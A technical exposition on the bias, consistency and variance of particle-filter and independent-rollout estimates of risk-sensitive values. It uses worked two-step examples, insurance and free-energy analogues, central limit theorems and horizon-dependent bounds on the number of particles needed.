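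This is Jensen's inequality for the logarithm, and Maddison and colleagues use it the same way in the paper that introduced the particle value. The proof assumes only that the mean is correct, so it also covers independent rollouts and every unbiased resampling scheme. If the mean is wrong, the bias can have the opposite sign. In the two-step example, where option A gives rewards of +1 and then −3 and option B gives zero reward, multiplying the average weights of two particles at β = 1 without resampling gives an expected estimate of −0.512, above the target of −0.566.

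For independent rollouts, equality holds exactly when the return is constant. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove this, along with the sign of the bias, for every number of rollouts. With two or more particles and multinomial resampling, equality requires the stronger condition that all trajectories collect the same reward at each step. Suppose that two trajectories first differ in their rewards at step t. With positive probability, some particles are on one of them at that step, the rest are on the other, and resampling then fills all K places with copies from a single one. Ẑ_K must be the same whichever trajectory is copied, so both must have the same total reward after t. All K particles can also follow one trajectory from the start, in which case Ẑ_K is exp(βG) for that trajectory, so both must have the same return. Their rewards at t must then be equal too, which is a contradiction.

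The particle estimate can therefore be biased even when the return is certain. If option A gives rewards of +1 and then −1, both options return 0 and independent rollouts always give the right answer. But with two particles at β = 1, the expected particle estimate is −0.032.

Kitagawa checked a real particle filter on a model whose exact log-likelihood is known. He ran the filter 100 times for each combination of five parameter values and three particle numbers. For the two smaller particle numbers, all ten average estimates are below the exact values, by between 0.18 and 1.60. For the largest, two of the five averages are above the exact values, one of them by 0.14, which is more than three standard errors. A correct filter for the same model cannot overestimate the log-likelihood on average, so these figures probably also contain some other small error.

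### How the bias can reverse a decision

With two particles in the two-step example, the returned value at β = 1 is −2 if both particles draw A and 0 if both draw B. If they draw one of each, it averages −1.237. Weighting these values by their probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½ gives the particle value of −1.118. The table compares it with the target and with the expectation of the independent-rollout estimate.

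| K = 2 | β = 1 | β = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive value V_β | −0.566 | −1.434 |
| Particle value | −1.118 | −0.882 |
| Independent-rollout value | −0.783 | −1.217 |

The particle bias is −0.552 at β = 1 and +0.552 at β = −1. The two are exact opposites because, in this example, changing the sign of β is equivalent to swapping the two options and rescaling the weights at each step.

Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of −1 instead of the gamble. A risk-averse agent with β = −1 values the gamble at −1.434, so it should take the payment, but the particle value of −0.882 would lead it to gamble. A risk-seeking agent with β = 1 should gamble, but the particle value of −1.118 would lead it to take the payment. The bias reverses both decisions. The independent-rollout values are on the correct side of −1 in both cases.

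An agent usually acts on a single estimate, not the average of many. At β = −1, one run with two particles gives a value above −1 with probability 0.52, compared with 0.25 for two independent rollouts.

For a risk-averse agent the error is always optimistic, which Jonnalagadda and colleagues call the unfavourable direction for safety-critical use. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, study the same problem in insurance. The lowest premium that an insurer with risk aversion α should accept for a loss ξ is (1/α) log E[exp(αξ)]. The exponent is positive in this risk-averse calculation because ξ is a loss. Estimating the expectation from past losses gives a premium that is too low on average. They simulated losses from a gamma distribution with shape 10 and scale 0.24, repeating each estimate 10,000 times. The more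 risk-averse insurers still underestimated the premium significantly with 500 past losses.

### An exact expression for the bias

The earlier proof of exactness that compares the filter with a second procedure, which always keeps one reweighted trajectory, also gives the bias. In that proof, the ratio of a run's probabilities under the second procedure and under the filter is Ẑ_K/m. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second procedure from the filter is the average, over runs of the filter, of the logarithm of the inverse ratio:

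D(filter ‖ second procedure) = E[log(m/Ẑ_K)] = log m − E[log Ẑ_K].

Dividing by β gives V_β − V_β,K = D/β. A divergence is never negative, so this again proves the sign of the bias. In the two-step example the divergence is 0.552. *Filtering Variational Objectives* (Maddison et al.) credits the expression to work by Le, Igl and others that appeared at about the same time.

In *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference*, Domke and Sheldon (2018) derive the version for independent samples. It can be interpreted as running K independent rollouts and selecting one with probability proportional to exp(βG). The selected trajectory is almost a draw from the reweighted distribution when K is large, but often not when K is small, because the sample may contain none of the trajectories that the reweighting favours. They show that the divergence is the sum of the distance between the selected trajectory's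 distribution and the reweighted distribution, and a term that measures how much the selection distorts the distribution of the remaining trajectories.

### The leading term

The exact expression is no easier to compute than V_β itself, but a Taylor expansion gives a useful approximation. Let Δ = Ẑ_K/m − 1 be the relative error of the exponential-scale estimate. Its mean is zero and its variance is the relative variance, v. From

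log(1 + Δ) = Δ − Δ²/2 + remainder,

taking expectations gives E[log Ẑ_K] − log m ≈ −v/2. Dividing by β gives

V_β,K − V_β ≈ −v/(2β).

For independent rollouts, v is 1/K times the relative variance of a single exp(βG), so the bias is proportional to 1/K. For particles, v also depends on how the horizon and the resampling interact.

Dropping the remainder needs justification, because the logarithm goes to −∞ as Ẑ_K approaches zero. Proposition 1(c) of *Filtering Variational Objectives* gives sufficient conditions for any positive, unbiased estimate. Let g(K) = E[(Ẑ_K − m)⁶] be the sixth central moment. If E[1/Ẑ_K] stays bounded as K grows, then

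log m − E[log Ẑ_K] = v/2 + O(√g(K)).

The proof writes the remainder as the integral of x²/(1 + x) from 0 to Δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the integral of a product by the square roots of the integrals of the squares, shows that its size is at most

(1/(1 + Δ))^½ × (Δ⁶/5)^½.

Applying the same inequality to the expectation shows that the remainder is at most (E[1/(1 + Δ)])^½ × (E[Δ⁶]/5)^½. The first factor is bounded by assumption, since 1/(1 + Δ) = m/Ẑ_K, and the second is proportional to √g(K).

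With bounded rewards and a fixed horizon, g(K) shrinks like 1/K³ for both independent rollouts and particles. The remainder is then at most of order K^(−3/2), so the leading term, of order 1/K, dominates for large K.

The condition on 1/Ẑ_K rules out estimates that come too close to zero. It holds in any finite Markov decision process with finite rewards, because if βR_t is never below −c, then every average weight is at least exp(−c) and Ẑ_K is at least exp(−cn). It fails when some outcomes are forbidden and have weight zero. Suppose each of 100 independent rollouts has weight 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average weight has a relative variance of 0.01, so the formula gives a bias of −0.005 at β = 1. The actual bias is −∞, because there is a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ that all 100 weights are zero.

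Positive weights that can be arbitrarily small fall between these two cases. Maddison and colleagues show that, if such weights are independent, the expected inverse of their average stays bounded when the probability of a weight below x is at most Cx^(1+ε) near zero, for some positive C and ε. They first bound E[1/w] for a single weight w, then use the fact that an arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean to show that averaging more weights cannot increase the expected inverse.

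A finite sixth moment is not necessary when the rollouts are independent. Domke and Sheldon keep the condition on the inverse but require only a finite moment of some order above two, and they obtain the same leading term. For the gamma-distributed losses above, the sixth moment of exp(αξ) is finite only for α below 0.69, whereas some moment of order above two is finite for every α below 2.08. Of the positive values that Sadana and colleagues test (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2), the sixth moment is finite only for 0.5.

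For bounded independent returns, Lemma 21 of Jonnalagadda and colleagues also gives an explicit limit on the error. With X = exp(βG), the bias is

−Var(X)/(2β m² K) + r_K, where |r_K| ≤ C/K².

The constant is

C = (1/|β|) × [ |M₃|/(3m³) + (3 Var(X)² + M₄)/(4x_min⁴) ].

Here M₃ and M₄ are the third and fourth central moments of X. If no return exceeds R̄ in absolute value, then x_min = exp(−|β|R̄). The proof takes the Taylor expansion to fourth order and uses the exact moments of an average.

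The bound holds for every K, but it can be very loose because x_min enters to the fourth power. In the two-step example at β = 1, C is about 104, and the bound guarantees that the leading term is larger than the remainder only for K ≥ 360. The table shows that the approximation is already good with ten rollouts.

| Two-step example, β = 1 | Relative variance of the estimate | Predicted bias | Actual bias |
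|---|---|---|---|
| 2 particles | 0.766 | −0.383 | −0.552 |
| 2 independent rollouts | 0.290 | −0.145 | −0.217 |
| 10 independent rollouts | 0.058 | −0.029 | −0.032 |

### When the formula fails

In the two-step example, the formula gives the right order of magnitude even at K = 2, but its error can be much larger when the return G is normally distributed. If G has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β = 1, then V_1 = μ + σ²/2 and the relative variance of a single exp(G) is exp(σ²) − 1, so the predicted bias with K independent rollouts is −(exp(σ²) − 1)/(2K). We computed the actual biases in the table below by numerical integration.

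| Standard deviation | K | Predicted bias | Actual bias | Lowest possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −0.086 | −0.074 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 100 | −40.5 | −0.65 | −4.5 |

The last column is a floor that holds for any distribution of returns. For β > 0, Jensen's inequality applied to the K returns in one sample gives

(1/β) log[(exp(βG¹) + ... + exp(βG^K))/K] ≥ (G¹ + ... + G^K)/K.

The independent-rollout estimate is therefore never below the plain average of the same returns, so its expectation is at least E[G]. Its bias is then at least E[G] − V_β, the bias of a single rollout. For the normal return, this lower bound is −σ²/2. When β is negative, the inequalities reverse and E[G] − V_β becomes an upper bound on the bias.

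For σ = 3, the predicted bias is below the floor for every K up to 900, because the variance of exp(G) depends on returns that almost never occur. Most of E[exp(2G)] comes from returns near μ + 18, six standard deviations above the mean, and a normal variable exceeds that level about once in a billion draws. Such a return makes Ẑ_K enormous, and the Taylor expansion is then very inaccurate. If Ẑ_K is 1,000 times too large, its logarithm is too high by 6.9, but the first two terms of the expansion give −498,000.

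The actual bias comes from less extreme returns. Most of E[exp(G)] comes from returns near μ + 9, three standard deviations above the mean. Only about one in eight samples of 100 returns contains a return above that level, and the other samples mostly give estimates that are too low.

This failure can occur even when the moments are finite. For the gamma-distributed losses with α = 2 and 500 samples, Domke and Sheldon's conditions hold, but the predicted bias is about −99,600. The actual bias cannot be below −0.87, because the true value is 3.27 and the mean loss is 2.4. At α = 0.5, the relative variance of a single exponential is only 0.21, and the predicted bias with 50 samples is −0.004.

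The floor applies to independent rollouts but not to particles. In the two-step example at β = 1, the floor E[G] − V_1 is −0.434, but the particle bias is −0.552. The argument fails for particles because resampling changes which rewards they collect. After the first step, resampling favours option A, whose second reward is −3. The expected average reward per particle, summed over both steps, is therefore −1.347, while the expected return is −1. Jensen's inequality at each step still gives a lower bound of −1.347 on the particle value, but this bound is weaker.

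### The same bias in free-energy estimates

Physicists have studied this bias since at least the 1990s, because they use the same estimator to measure free energy. The free-energy difference between two states of a system, ΔF, is the work needed to move it from one to the other infinitely slowly at constant temperature. Faster processes need more work on average, and the excess is the dissipated work. In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski proved that, however fast the process,

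ΔF = −log E[exp(−W)],

where W is the work in one repetition and both quantities are in units of thermal energy. The right-hand side is the risk-sensitive value of W at β = −1. An estimate from finitely many independent measurements is therefore too high on average, like the estimate of a risk-averse agent.

The floor appears in this literature as an upper bound. Jarzynski's *Equilibrium free energy differences from nonequilibrium measurements* shows that the exponential average of two or more simulations is less biased than the plain average of the work, although it may fluctuate considerably more. *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences* (Suárez, Silbey and Oppenheim, 2011) states that the bias equals the mean dissipated work for a single measurement and never increases as independent measurements are added. For normally distributed work, the single-measurement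 bias is σ²/2, as in the example above.

Zuckerman and Woolf derived the leading term for this application in *Theory of Systematic Computational Error in Free Energy Differences*. Wood and colleagues had earlier estimated the bias for K measurements as σ²/(2K), which Zuckerman and Woolf show is the small-σ limit of (exp(σ²) − 1)/(2K). For σ = 3 and K = 100, the older formula gives 0.045 and the newer one 40.5, while the actual bias is 0.65. They warn that the expansion is accurate for wide distributions only when K is very large.

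They also found that, for any distribution where the exponential has finite variance, the bias in units of thermal energy is, to leading order, half the variance of the estimate. In the notation used here, the bias is approximately −(β/2) times the variance of (1/β) log Ẑ_K. For two particles in the two-step example at β = 1, this gives −0.638. The actual bias is −0.552, and the prediction from the relative variance is −0.383.

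If the variance of exp(βG) is infinite, the bias shrinks more slowly than 1/K. This can happen when the return G has an exponential tail. If P(G > x) = exp(−1.5x) and β = 1, Zuckerman and Woolf's result implies that the bias falls like 1/√K, so 100 times as many rollouts reduce the bias only tenfold.

Suárez and colleagues describe what happens at large σ, where the expansion is of no use. The number of measurements needed is about K_c = exp(σ²/2). As σ grows, the bias for K < K_c approaches

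(σ²/2) × (1 − √(log K/log K_c))²,

and for K > K_c it becomes negligible relative to σ²/2. At σ = 3, K_c is 90, so the limiting formula gives no bias at K = 100. The actual bias is still 0.65, or 14% of the maximum, because the transition is gradual at moderate σ. *Free energy inference from partial work measurements in small systems* (2015) likewise puts the number of measurements needed at roughly the exponential of the typical dissipated work. It adds that when the work is the sum of two independent normal contributions, the bias of the sum is greater than the sum of the two biases.

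The bias also affects laboratory measurements. *Folding Free Energy Determination of an RNA Three-Way Junction Using Fluctuation Theorems* estimates the folding free energy of an RNA molecule from repeated unfolding and refolding. The unfolding and refolding measurements should give the same answer, but the two finite-sample estimates disagree when the process dissipates a lot of work.

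## Consistency as the number of particles grows

For a fixed horizon, the random error and the bias of the particle estimate both vanish as K grows. With enough particles, a single run almost certainly returns a number close to V_β. It is a separate claim that the particle value V_β,K, which is the average over runs, also converges to V_β.

The estimate can converge to the correct value as K grows even if its expected value does not. In the earlier example of independent weights that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, almost every run with a large K gives a result close to log ½ = −0.693. But the expected result is −∞ at every K, because all K weights are zero with probability 2^−K, and the estimate is then log 0 = −∞.

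### The law of large numbers for particles

The ordinary law of large numbers applies to averages of independent draws, but particles are dependent because two of them can share a parent. The particles of one generation are independent given the previous generation, so consistency can be proved by induction over time. The argument is short for the standard filter. *Particle filter efficiency under limited communication* (Sen and Thiery, 2019) proves consistency for a family of filters in which each particle may choose its parent from only a few others.

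**Claim.** Let f be any function of state and action. As K grows, the average of f over the particles at time t converges in probability to its expectation under η_t, the distribution of the state and action at time t after reweighting by all earlier rewards. (Convergence in probability means that the chance of an error larger than ε tends to zero for every ε > 0.)

*Proof.* At t = 0 the particles draw their actions independently, so the ordinary law applies. Suppose that the claim holds at time t. Given the particles at time t, each particle at time t + 1 is an independent draw, for which the expected value of f is

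Σ_j w_t^j g(S_t^j, A_t^j) / Σ_j w_t^j,

where g(s, a) is the expected value of f one step after state s and action a. After we divide the numerator and the denominator by K, each is an average over the particles at time t, so each converges to a constant. The ratio of these constants is the expectation of f under η_{t+1}. The actual average of f at time t + 1 differs from the ratio above by a random error with variance at most B²/K, where B is the largest absolute value of f. This error also vanishes. ∎

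Choosing f = exp(βr) shows that Z_t converges to the mean weight under η_t. Ẑ_K therefore converges to the product of these T + 1 limits, which is E[exp(βG)]. Since the logarithm is continuous, the particle estimate converges to V_β.

*Variance estimation in the particle filter* (Lee and Whiteley, 2016) gives the stronger result that the sequence of estimates Ẑ_K converges almost surely, that is, with probability 1. *A simple scheme for the parallelisation of particle filters* (Crisan, Míguez and Ríos, 2014) uses the bound that the root-mean-square error of an average at time t is at most c_t B/√K. The constant c_t does not depend on K, but it increases with t unless the model satisfies further conditions.

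All three papers assume that the weights are positive and bounded above, which is always true in a finite Markov decision process. When β is positive, this assumption allows arbitrarily low rewards but not arbitrarily high ones.

### Convergence of the expected value

To prove that the particle value is consistent, Maddison and colleagues (2017) cite the consistency of Ẑ_K and write that the rest of the proof follows from exchanging the limit with an expectation. The example with weights of zero shows that this exchange needs a justification. When rewards are bounded, the justification takes only a few lines.

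**Theorem.** If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, V_β,K converges to V_β as K grows.

*Proof.* Every weight lies between exp(−|β|M) and exp(|β|M), so every average Z_t does too, and (1/β) log Z_t is between −M and M. Adding the T + 1 terms shows that the particle estimate is at most (T + 1)M in absolute value, in every run and for every K. The same bound holds for V_β. For any ε > 0, we can therefore split the runs into those with an error of at most ε and the rest:

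|V_β,K − V_β| ≤ ε + 2(T + 1)M × P(error greater than ε).

The probability tends to zero by the law of large numbers, and ε can be as small as we like. ∎

This follows from the dominated convergence theorem, which allows the limit and the expectation to be exchanged when a single random variable with finite expectation bounds all the estimates. A finite Markov decision process has finitely many rewards, so a bound M always exists.

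For unbounded rewards, Maddison and colleagues show in *Filtering Variational Objectives* that consistency holds if Ẑ_K converges almost surely and the variables log Ẑ_K are uniformly integrable. Uniform integrability means that E|log Ẑ_K| is finite and that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for all K, any event with probability below δ contributes less than ε to E|log Ẑ_K|. Consistency then follows from Vitali's convergence theorem. The condition fails in the example with weights of zero, where an event of probability 2^−K contributes an infinite amount.

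We can often check this condition through the inverse of Ẑ_K. Since (log x)² ≤ x for x ≥ 1 and (log x)² ≤ 1/x for x ≤ 1,

E[(log Ẑ_K)²] ≤ E[Ẑ_K] + E[1/Ẑ_K].

The first term on the right equals E[exp(βG)] for every K. If the second term stays bounded as K grows, so does the left-hand side, which is enough for uniform integrability. Very large values of Ẑ_K therefore cannot prevent the expected logarithm from converging, but values near zero can. For independent rollouts, E[1/Ẑ_K] is at most E[exp(−βG)], so the boundedness condition holds when returns are normally distributed.

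### The central limit theorem

The size of the random error depends on how much the particles at each step differ in what they will contribute from then on. The proof that Ẑ_K is unbiased used h_t(s, a), the expectation of exp(β × the total reward after time t) given state s and action a at time t. The normalised future weight, u_t(s, a), is h_t(s, a) times the current weight exp(βr(s, a)), divided by the mean of this product under η_t. It therefore has mean 1 under η_t, and a particle with u_t = 2 is expected to contribute twice as much as average.

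**Theorem.** For a finite Markov decision process with a fixed horizon and multinomial resampling, √K (Ẑ_K/E[exp(βG)] − 1) converges in distribution to a normal variable with mean zero and variance

σ² = Var(u_0) + Var(u_1) + ... + Var(u_T),

where Var(u_t) is the variance under η_t.

The sum follows from the earlier proof of exactness, which defined C_t as the estimate so far multiplied by the average of w_t^i h_t^i and showed that the expected value of C_{t+1}, given the run up to time t, is C_t. The error of Ẑ_K is the sum of C_0 − E[exp(βG)] and the changes C_1 − C_0, ..., C_T − C_{T−1}. Each change has mean zero given the past, so the changes are uncorrelated and their variances add. Given the past, each change is a constant multiplied by the error of an average of K independent draws. For large K, its variance relative to the squared mean of Ẑ_K is Var(u_t)/K.

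Sen and Thiery prove the theorem by induction. Bérard and colleagues quote it, then show that a different limit applies when the horizon grows in proportion to K. Convergence in distribution does not by itself determine the limit of the variance, but Lee and Whiteley show separately that K times the relative variance of Ẑ_K tends to σ².

The delta method approximates the logarithm by its tangent at the mean of Ẑ_K. The error in log Ẑ_K is then approximately the relative error of Ẑ_K, so the particle estimate is approximately normal around V_β with standard deviation σ/(|β|√K). The linear term has mean zero, so the leading bias comes from the curvature of the logarithm. Substituting σ²/K for the relative variance in the earlier formula gives a leading bias of −σ²/(2βK). The standard deviation is 2√K/σ times the size of this bias, so with many particles most of the error in a single run is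 random.

The normal approximation can require a very large number of particles when returns vary widely. In the insurance example of Sadana and colleagues, with gamma-distributed losses and a risk aversion of 2, the true premium is 3.27, but the formula gives a standard deviation of about 316 for an estimate from 500 independent samples. They explain this using the influence function, which measures the first-order effect of one observation on the estimate and is the linear term in the delta method. The mean loss, 2.4, has an influence of −0.41, while a loss of 6 has an influence of 117. Only about one loss in 4,500 exceeds 6, so most samples of 500 contain none, and the normal approximation is useless at this sample size.

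### The variance in the two-step example

In the two-step example, option A gives a reward of +1 and then −3, and option B gives no reward. At β = 1, the normalised future weights are as follows.

| Step | Probability of A under η_t | u_t for A | u_t for B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0.238 | 1.762 | 0.580 |
| Second | 0.731 | 0.163 | 3.275 | 1.904 |

The sum is σ² = 2.484. For independent rollouts, the corresponding number is the relative variance of a single exp(G), which is 0.580, so the particle filter needs about 4.3 times as many trajectories for the same accuracy.

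Resampling makes the estimate worse here for two reasons. First, option A has the higher weight after one step, so resampling raises its share of the particles from 50% to 73%, although A accounts for only 12% of E[exp(G)]. The estimate then depends heavily on the few remaining copies of B, and their number is random. Second, the first draw already determines the second reward, so simulating the copies adds no information, and all of the second variance, 1.904, is noise from resampling.

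Resampling helps when later rewards depend on new chance events. Suppose a new coin flip decides at each of two steps whether the reward is 0 or −2. At β = 1 the variance at each step is 0.580, so σ² is 1.160 for particles. For independent rollouts it is 1.580² − 1 = 1.496, because a trajectory with reward 0 at the first step keeps its large weight, which is then multiplied by its weight at the second step. Resampling resets the weights to be equal between the steps.

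We can check how soon the formulas become accurate in the original example. We computed the actual biases in the table by summing over all outcomes for K = 10 and by a second-order expansion for larger K.

| Particles K | Predicted standard deviation | Predicted bias | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.498 | −0.124 | −0.154 |
| 100 | 0.158 | −0.0124 | −0.0127 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | −0.00124 | −0.00124 |

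Lee and Whiteley also give an exact formula for the second moment of Ẑ_K at any K, which Cérou and colleagues first proved in 2011 for a constant number of particles. In the example, the formula gives a relative variance of 2.484/K − 1.904/K². With two particles this is 0.766, the value we found earlier by listing the cases.

The number of particles can also differ between steps. Lee and Whiteley show that using c_t K particles at step t divides the variance from that step by c_t. For a fixed total number of particles, the total variance is lowest when the number at each step is proportional to the square root of the variance from that step with K particles. In the example, this puts 36% of the particles in the first step and 64% in the second, and reduces the total variance from 2.484 to 2.293.

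### Other resampling schemes

The theorem assumes multinomial resampling because this scheme makes the particles of a new generation independent given the old one. *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* shows that each resampling step adds conditional variance to the error. Schemes that spread the draws more evenly add less variance, but they make the draws dependent, so the limit theorem needs a different proof.

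*Central limit theorem for sequential Monte Carlo methods* covers both multinomial and residual resampling. In the two-step example, residual resampling always gives each copy of A one child and draws only the remaining places at random. This reduces the second variance from 1.904 to 1.204 and brings σ² down to 1.784.

Stratified resampling is harder to analyse. Flenghi and Jourdain (2023), in *Central limit theorem for the stratified resampling mechanism*, prove a limit theorem for one resampling step applied to independent particles. Their variance formula for the later steps of a filter depends on a conjecture, although their numerical experiments support it. The theorem requires the distribution of the weights to have a continuous part, so it does not cover a process with finitely many rewards.

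The two-step example is simple enough to treat directly. If we sort the particles so that all copies of A are adjacent, stratified and systematic resampling both keep A's total number of children within one of its expected value. The resampling noise then disappears in the limit, and σ² falls to 0.580, the same as for independent rollouts.

### Many small runs or one large run

With a fixed number of trajectories, we can do one large run or average the estimates from many small ones. For R runs of K particles, the average has variance about σ²/(β²RK), which depends only on the total number of particles. Averaging leaves the bias at about −σ²/(2βK), because all the runs have the same expectation.

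For independent rollouts of a standard normal return at β = 1, σ² = e − 1 = 1.718. One run with K = 10,000 and the average of a thousand runs with K = 10 both have a standard error of about 0.013, but the leading bias is −0.00009 for the single run and −0.086 for the average. The actual bias at K = 10 is −0.074, more than five standard errors, so a confidence interval computed from the spread of the thousand results would almost certainly miss the true value. For an average of R runs, the leading bias is larger in magnitude than the standard error once R exceeds 4K/σ², which is about 23 when K = 10.

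The same happens with particles. In the two-step example, as we average over more runs of ten particles each, the average approaches −0.720 instead of −0.566.

Crisan and colleagues find the same pattern when they split a particle filter into M independent filters of N particles to save time on parallel processors. Their estimates of averages over the hidden state are biased because each is a ratio of two estimates. The variance falls like 1/(MN) and the squared bias like 1/N², so splitting does not change the order of the mean squared error as long as M grows no faster than N.

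Vergé, Dubarry and colleagues (2013), in *On parallel implementation of Sequential Monte Carlo methods*, call the small filters islands and study what happens when they interact. At each step, their algorithm resamples whole islands in proportion to their average weights, then resamples the particles within each island. This reduces the bias but adds variance. The mean squared error typically falls when there are many small islands, but can rise when there are a few large ones.

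Repeated small samples cause a similar problem in training. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, fine-tune language models with objectives that include risk, estimating the risk from a sample at each update. Most such estimates are biased, and smaller step sizes do not remove the resulting error in training. They prove that the basic algorithm converges only to a neighbourhood of the solution, with size proportional to 1/m, where m is the sample size.

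For V_β itself, the remedy is to average the values of Ẑ_K before taking the logarithm, as described earlier. With independent rollouts, a thousand runs of ten rollouts each, combined this way, give exactly the same estimate as one run of 10,000. With particles the two estimates are not identical, but the relative variance of the combined estimate is still 1/R times that of one run, so the bias now falls as R grows.

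In the two-step example, the combined estimate with K = 10 has a relative variance of 2.294 divided by the total number of particles, slightly lower than the figure of about 2.484 for a single large filter. With K = 1 there is no resampling, and the figure falls to 0.580, the same as for independent rollouts. This advantage is specific to examples where resampling increases the variance, and Crisan and colleagues warn that filters with a single particle quickly degenerate in practice.

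## Long horizons and the number of particles needed

For a fixed horizon, the error of the particle estimate goes to zero as the number of particles K grows, but we also need to know how many particles a horizon of 100 or 1,000 steps requires. The number needed for a given relative variance grows only in proportion to the horizon if the effect of the process's past fades quickly enough, whereas the number of independent rollouts needed typically grows exponentially.

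### Rewards that are independent across time

The difference is easiest to see when the reward at every step is a fresh draw from one distribution, whatever the state. Let c be the relative variance of a single weight exp(βR_t), so that its second moment is 1 + c times its squared mean. For one trajectory, exp(βG) is a product of n independent weights, and the second moment of such a product is the product of the second moments. Its relative variance is therefore (1 + c)^n − 1, and averaging over K independent rollouts gives

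((1 + c)^n − 1)/K.

The particle filter averages first and multiplies afterwards. Each Z_t is an average of K weights and has relative variance c/K. The averages at different steps are independent here, so the relative variance of Ẑ_K is

(1 + c/K)^n − 1.

For c = 0.1, n = 100 and K = 1,000, this is 0.010 for particles and 13.8 for independent rollouts. We would need about 1.4 million independent rollouts to match the 1,000 particles.

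The particle formula is close to cn/K when K is much larger than cn, so K has to grow in proportion to the horizon. If K stays fixed, the relative variance eventually grows exponentially for particles too, roughly like exp(cn/K). (Resampling itself contributes nothing in this example, because all particles have the same prospects.)

The particle and independent-rollout estimates also differ in their bias after taking the logarithm. In the earlier example, where a new coin flip at each step decides whether the reward is 0 or −2, c is 0.580 at β = 1, and V_1 = −0.566n, or −56.6 for 100 steps. The bias of the particle estimate is n times the single-step bias, which comes to −0.293 for 100 steps with 100 particles. The independent-rollout estimate cannot exceed the highest return in the sample. For 100 rollouts of 100 steps, Hoeffding's inequality implies that this highest return averages at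 most −69.6, so the estimate is too low by at least 13 on average.

Discounting makes long horizons easier for both methods. With a discount factor γ, the relative variance of the weight at time t shrinks roughly like γ^(2t), so the sum over all steps stays below about c/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99, an infinite horizon is about as hard as 50 undiscounted steps.

### A linear bound under mixing

When rewards depend on the state, one unusual state can affect many later rewards. The general bound therefore needs a condition, called strong mixing, that limits how long such effects last. It requires a number of steps m and a constant C such that, for any starting states x and x′ and any destination, the expected weight of the trajectories that reach the destination from x in m steps is at most C times the expected weight from x′. Every starting state must therefore lead to the same destinations in m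 steps, and the total expected weight from one starting state can be at most C times that from another.

**Theorem.** Suppose that the weights are bounded above and that strong mixing holds with constant C. If K > C(n + 1), the relative variance of Ẑ_K is at most 4C(n + 1)/K.

This result comes from *A nonasymptotic theorem for unnormalized Feynman–Kac particle models* (Cérou, Del Moral and Guyader, 2011), and is given here as Whiteley and colleagues restate it. It was apparently the first linear bound for this kind of estimate.

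The proof starts from the exact second-moment formula mentioned earlier, which follows a pair of paths that coincide at each generation with probability 1/K. Whenever they coincide, both continue from the same state, so a state with unusually good prospects counts twice. If rewards are independent across time, each coincidence multiplies the second moment by exactly 1 + c. Under strong mixing, a constant factor still bounds the effect of each coincidence. Summing over all possible patterns of coincidences then bounds the relative variance, up to a constant, by

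(1 + C/(K − 1))^(n+1) − 1,

which has almost the same form as the formula for independent rewards. Once K exceeds 1 + C(n + 1), this expression is at most 2C(n + 1)/(K − 1), and hence at most 4C(n + 1)/K.

The bound's growth rate is more useful than its constant. In the example with a coin flip at every step, C is e² = 7.39, the ratio of the two possible weights. For 100 steps, the theorem applies only above about 750 particles, and at K = 1,000 its bound on the relative variance is 3.0, compared with an actual value of 0.060.

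A finite Markov decision process satisfies the condition if, for some m, every state-action pair that the policy uses can lead to every other in exactly m steps. The constant can still be very large. If rewards at one step can differ by L, the weights over m steps can differ by a factor of exp(|β|mL), so a large risk parameter increases the constant more when mixing is slow.

### Unbounded states and rewards

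Strong mixing rarely holds when the state can be any real number, because distant starting points lead to very different places. Whiteley and colleagues replace it with a drift condition, which uses a function V that grows with distance from the centre. From any state x outside a central region, the current weight times the expected value of exp(V) at the next state must be at most exp((1 − δ)V(x)) for some positive δ. A trajectory far from the centre must therefore tend either to return or to lose weight. Inside the central region, a local version of the mixing condition is enough.

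The relative variance still grows at most linearly with the horizon under these conditions and some technical ones. The bound now depends on the starting state and applies only to horizons above a minimum length, which also depends on that state. Whiteley and colleagues note that in risk-sensitive control the logarithm of the weight is often quadratic in the state and has no upper bound. Their stability result was the first of this kind to allow such weights.

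They tested the growth rate by simulation on three processes:

- **A random walk with standard normal steps.** The weight is exp(−x²), which corresponds to a reward of −x² at β = 1. The walk itself never settles down, but trajectories far from zero lose almost all their weight. Averages over 20,000 runs, with horizons up to 100 steps, show linear growth that depends strongly on the starting point.
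- **An autoregression.** The next state is 0.4 times the present one plus standard normal noise, and the weight is exp(|x|), which has no upper bound. With 10,000 particles and 10,000 runs, growth is again linear and the starting point matters less.
- **A Cox–Ingersoll–Ross process.** This model from finance describes a positive quantity, such as an interest rate, that tends to return to its average. The weight is x^0.01, so the product over 100 steps is a geometric mean. Growth is linear with 1,000 particles and 3,000 runs.

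They also note that the constants in their theorem are generally hard to calculate or estimate. The theorem therefore shows how K should change with the horizon but does not give a value for K.

These results assume the same weight function at every step, which excludes discounted rewards. *Stability Properties of Some Particle Filters* (Whiteley, 2013) proves a linear bound for weights that change over time, again using a drift condition. Earlier results of this type all relied on strong mixing.

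### Processes that do not forget

Without mixing, the number of particles needed can grow exponentially with the horizon. Extending the earlier two-step example to 20 steps shows how. A fair coin flip at the start permanently selects one of two options. Option A gives a reward of +1 in each of the first ten steps and −3 in each of the last ten, while option B gives zero reward throughout. At β = 1 the value is log(½(1 + e⁻²⁰)) = −0.693, and almost all of the expectation inside the logarithm comes from B.

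The filter's weights do not reflect this during the first ten steps, when A has the higher weight. By the eleventh step, the correct share of B is one particle in 22,000. With 1,000 particles, more than nine runs in ten have lost every copy of B by then and return about −20.7. A thousand independent rollouts keep both options, and their bias is about −0.0005. If we double the length of both phases, the share of B at the turning point falls to one in 485 million.

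However, strong mixing is sufficient but not necessary for good behaviour over long horizons. Even without mixing, if A pays 0 at every step and B pays −1, the early rewards are a correct guide to the later ones. The constant σ² in the central limit theorem then stays below 1.6 however long the horizon is.

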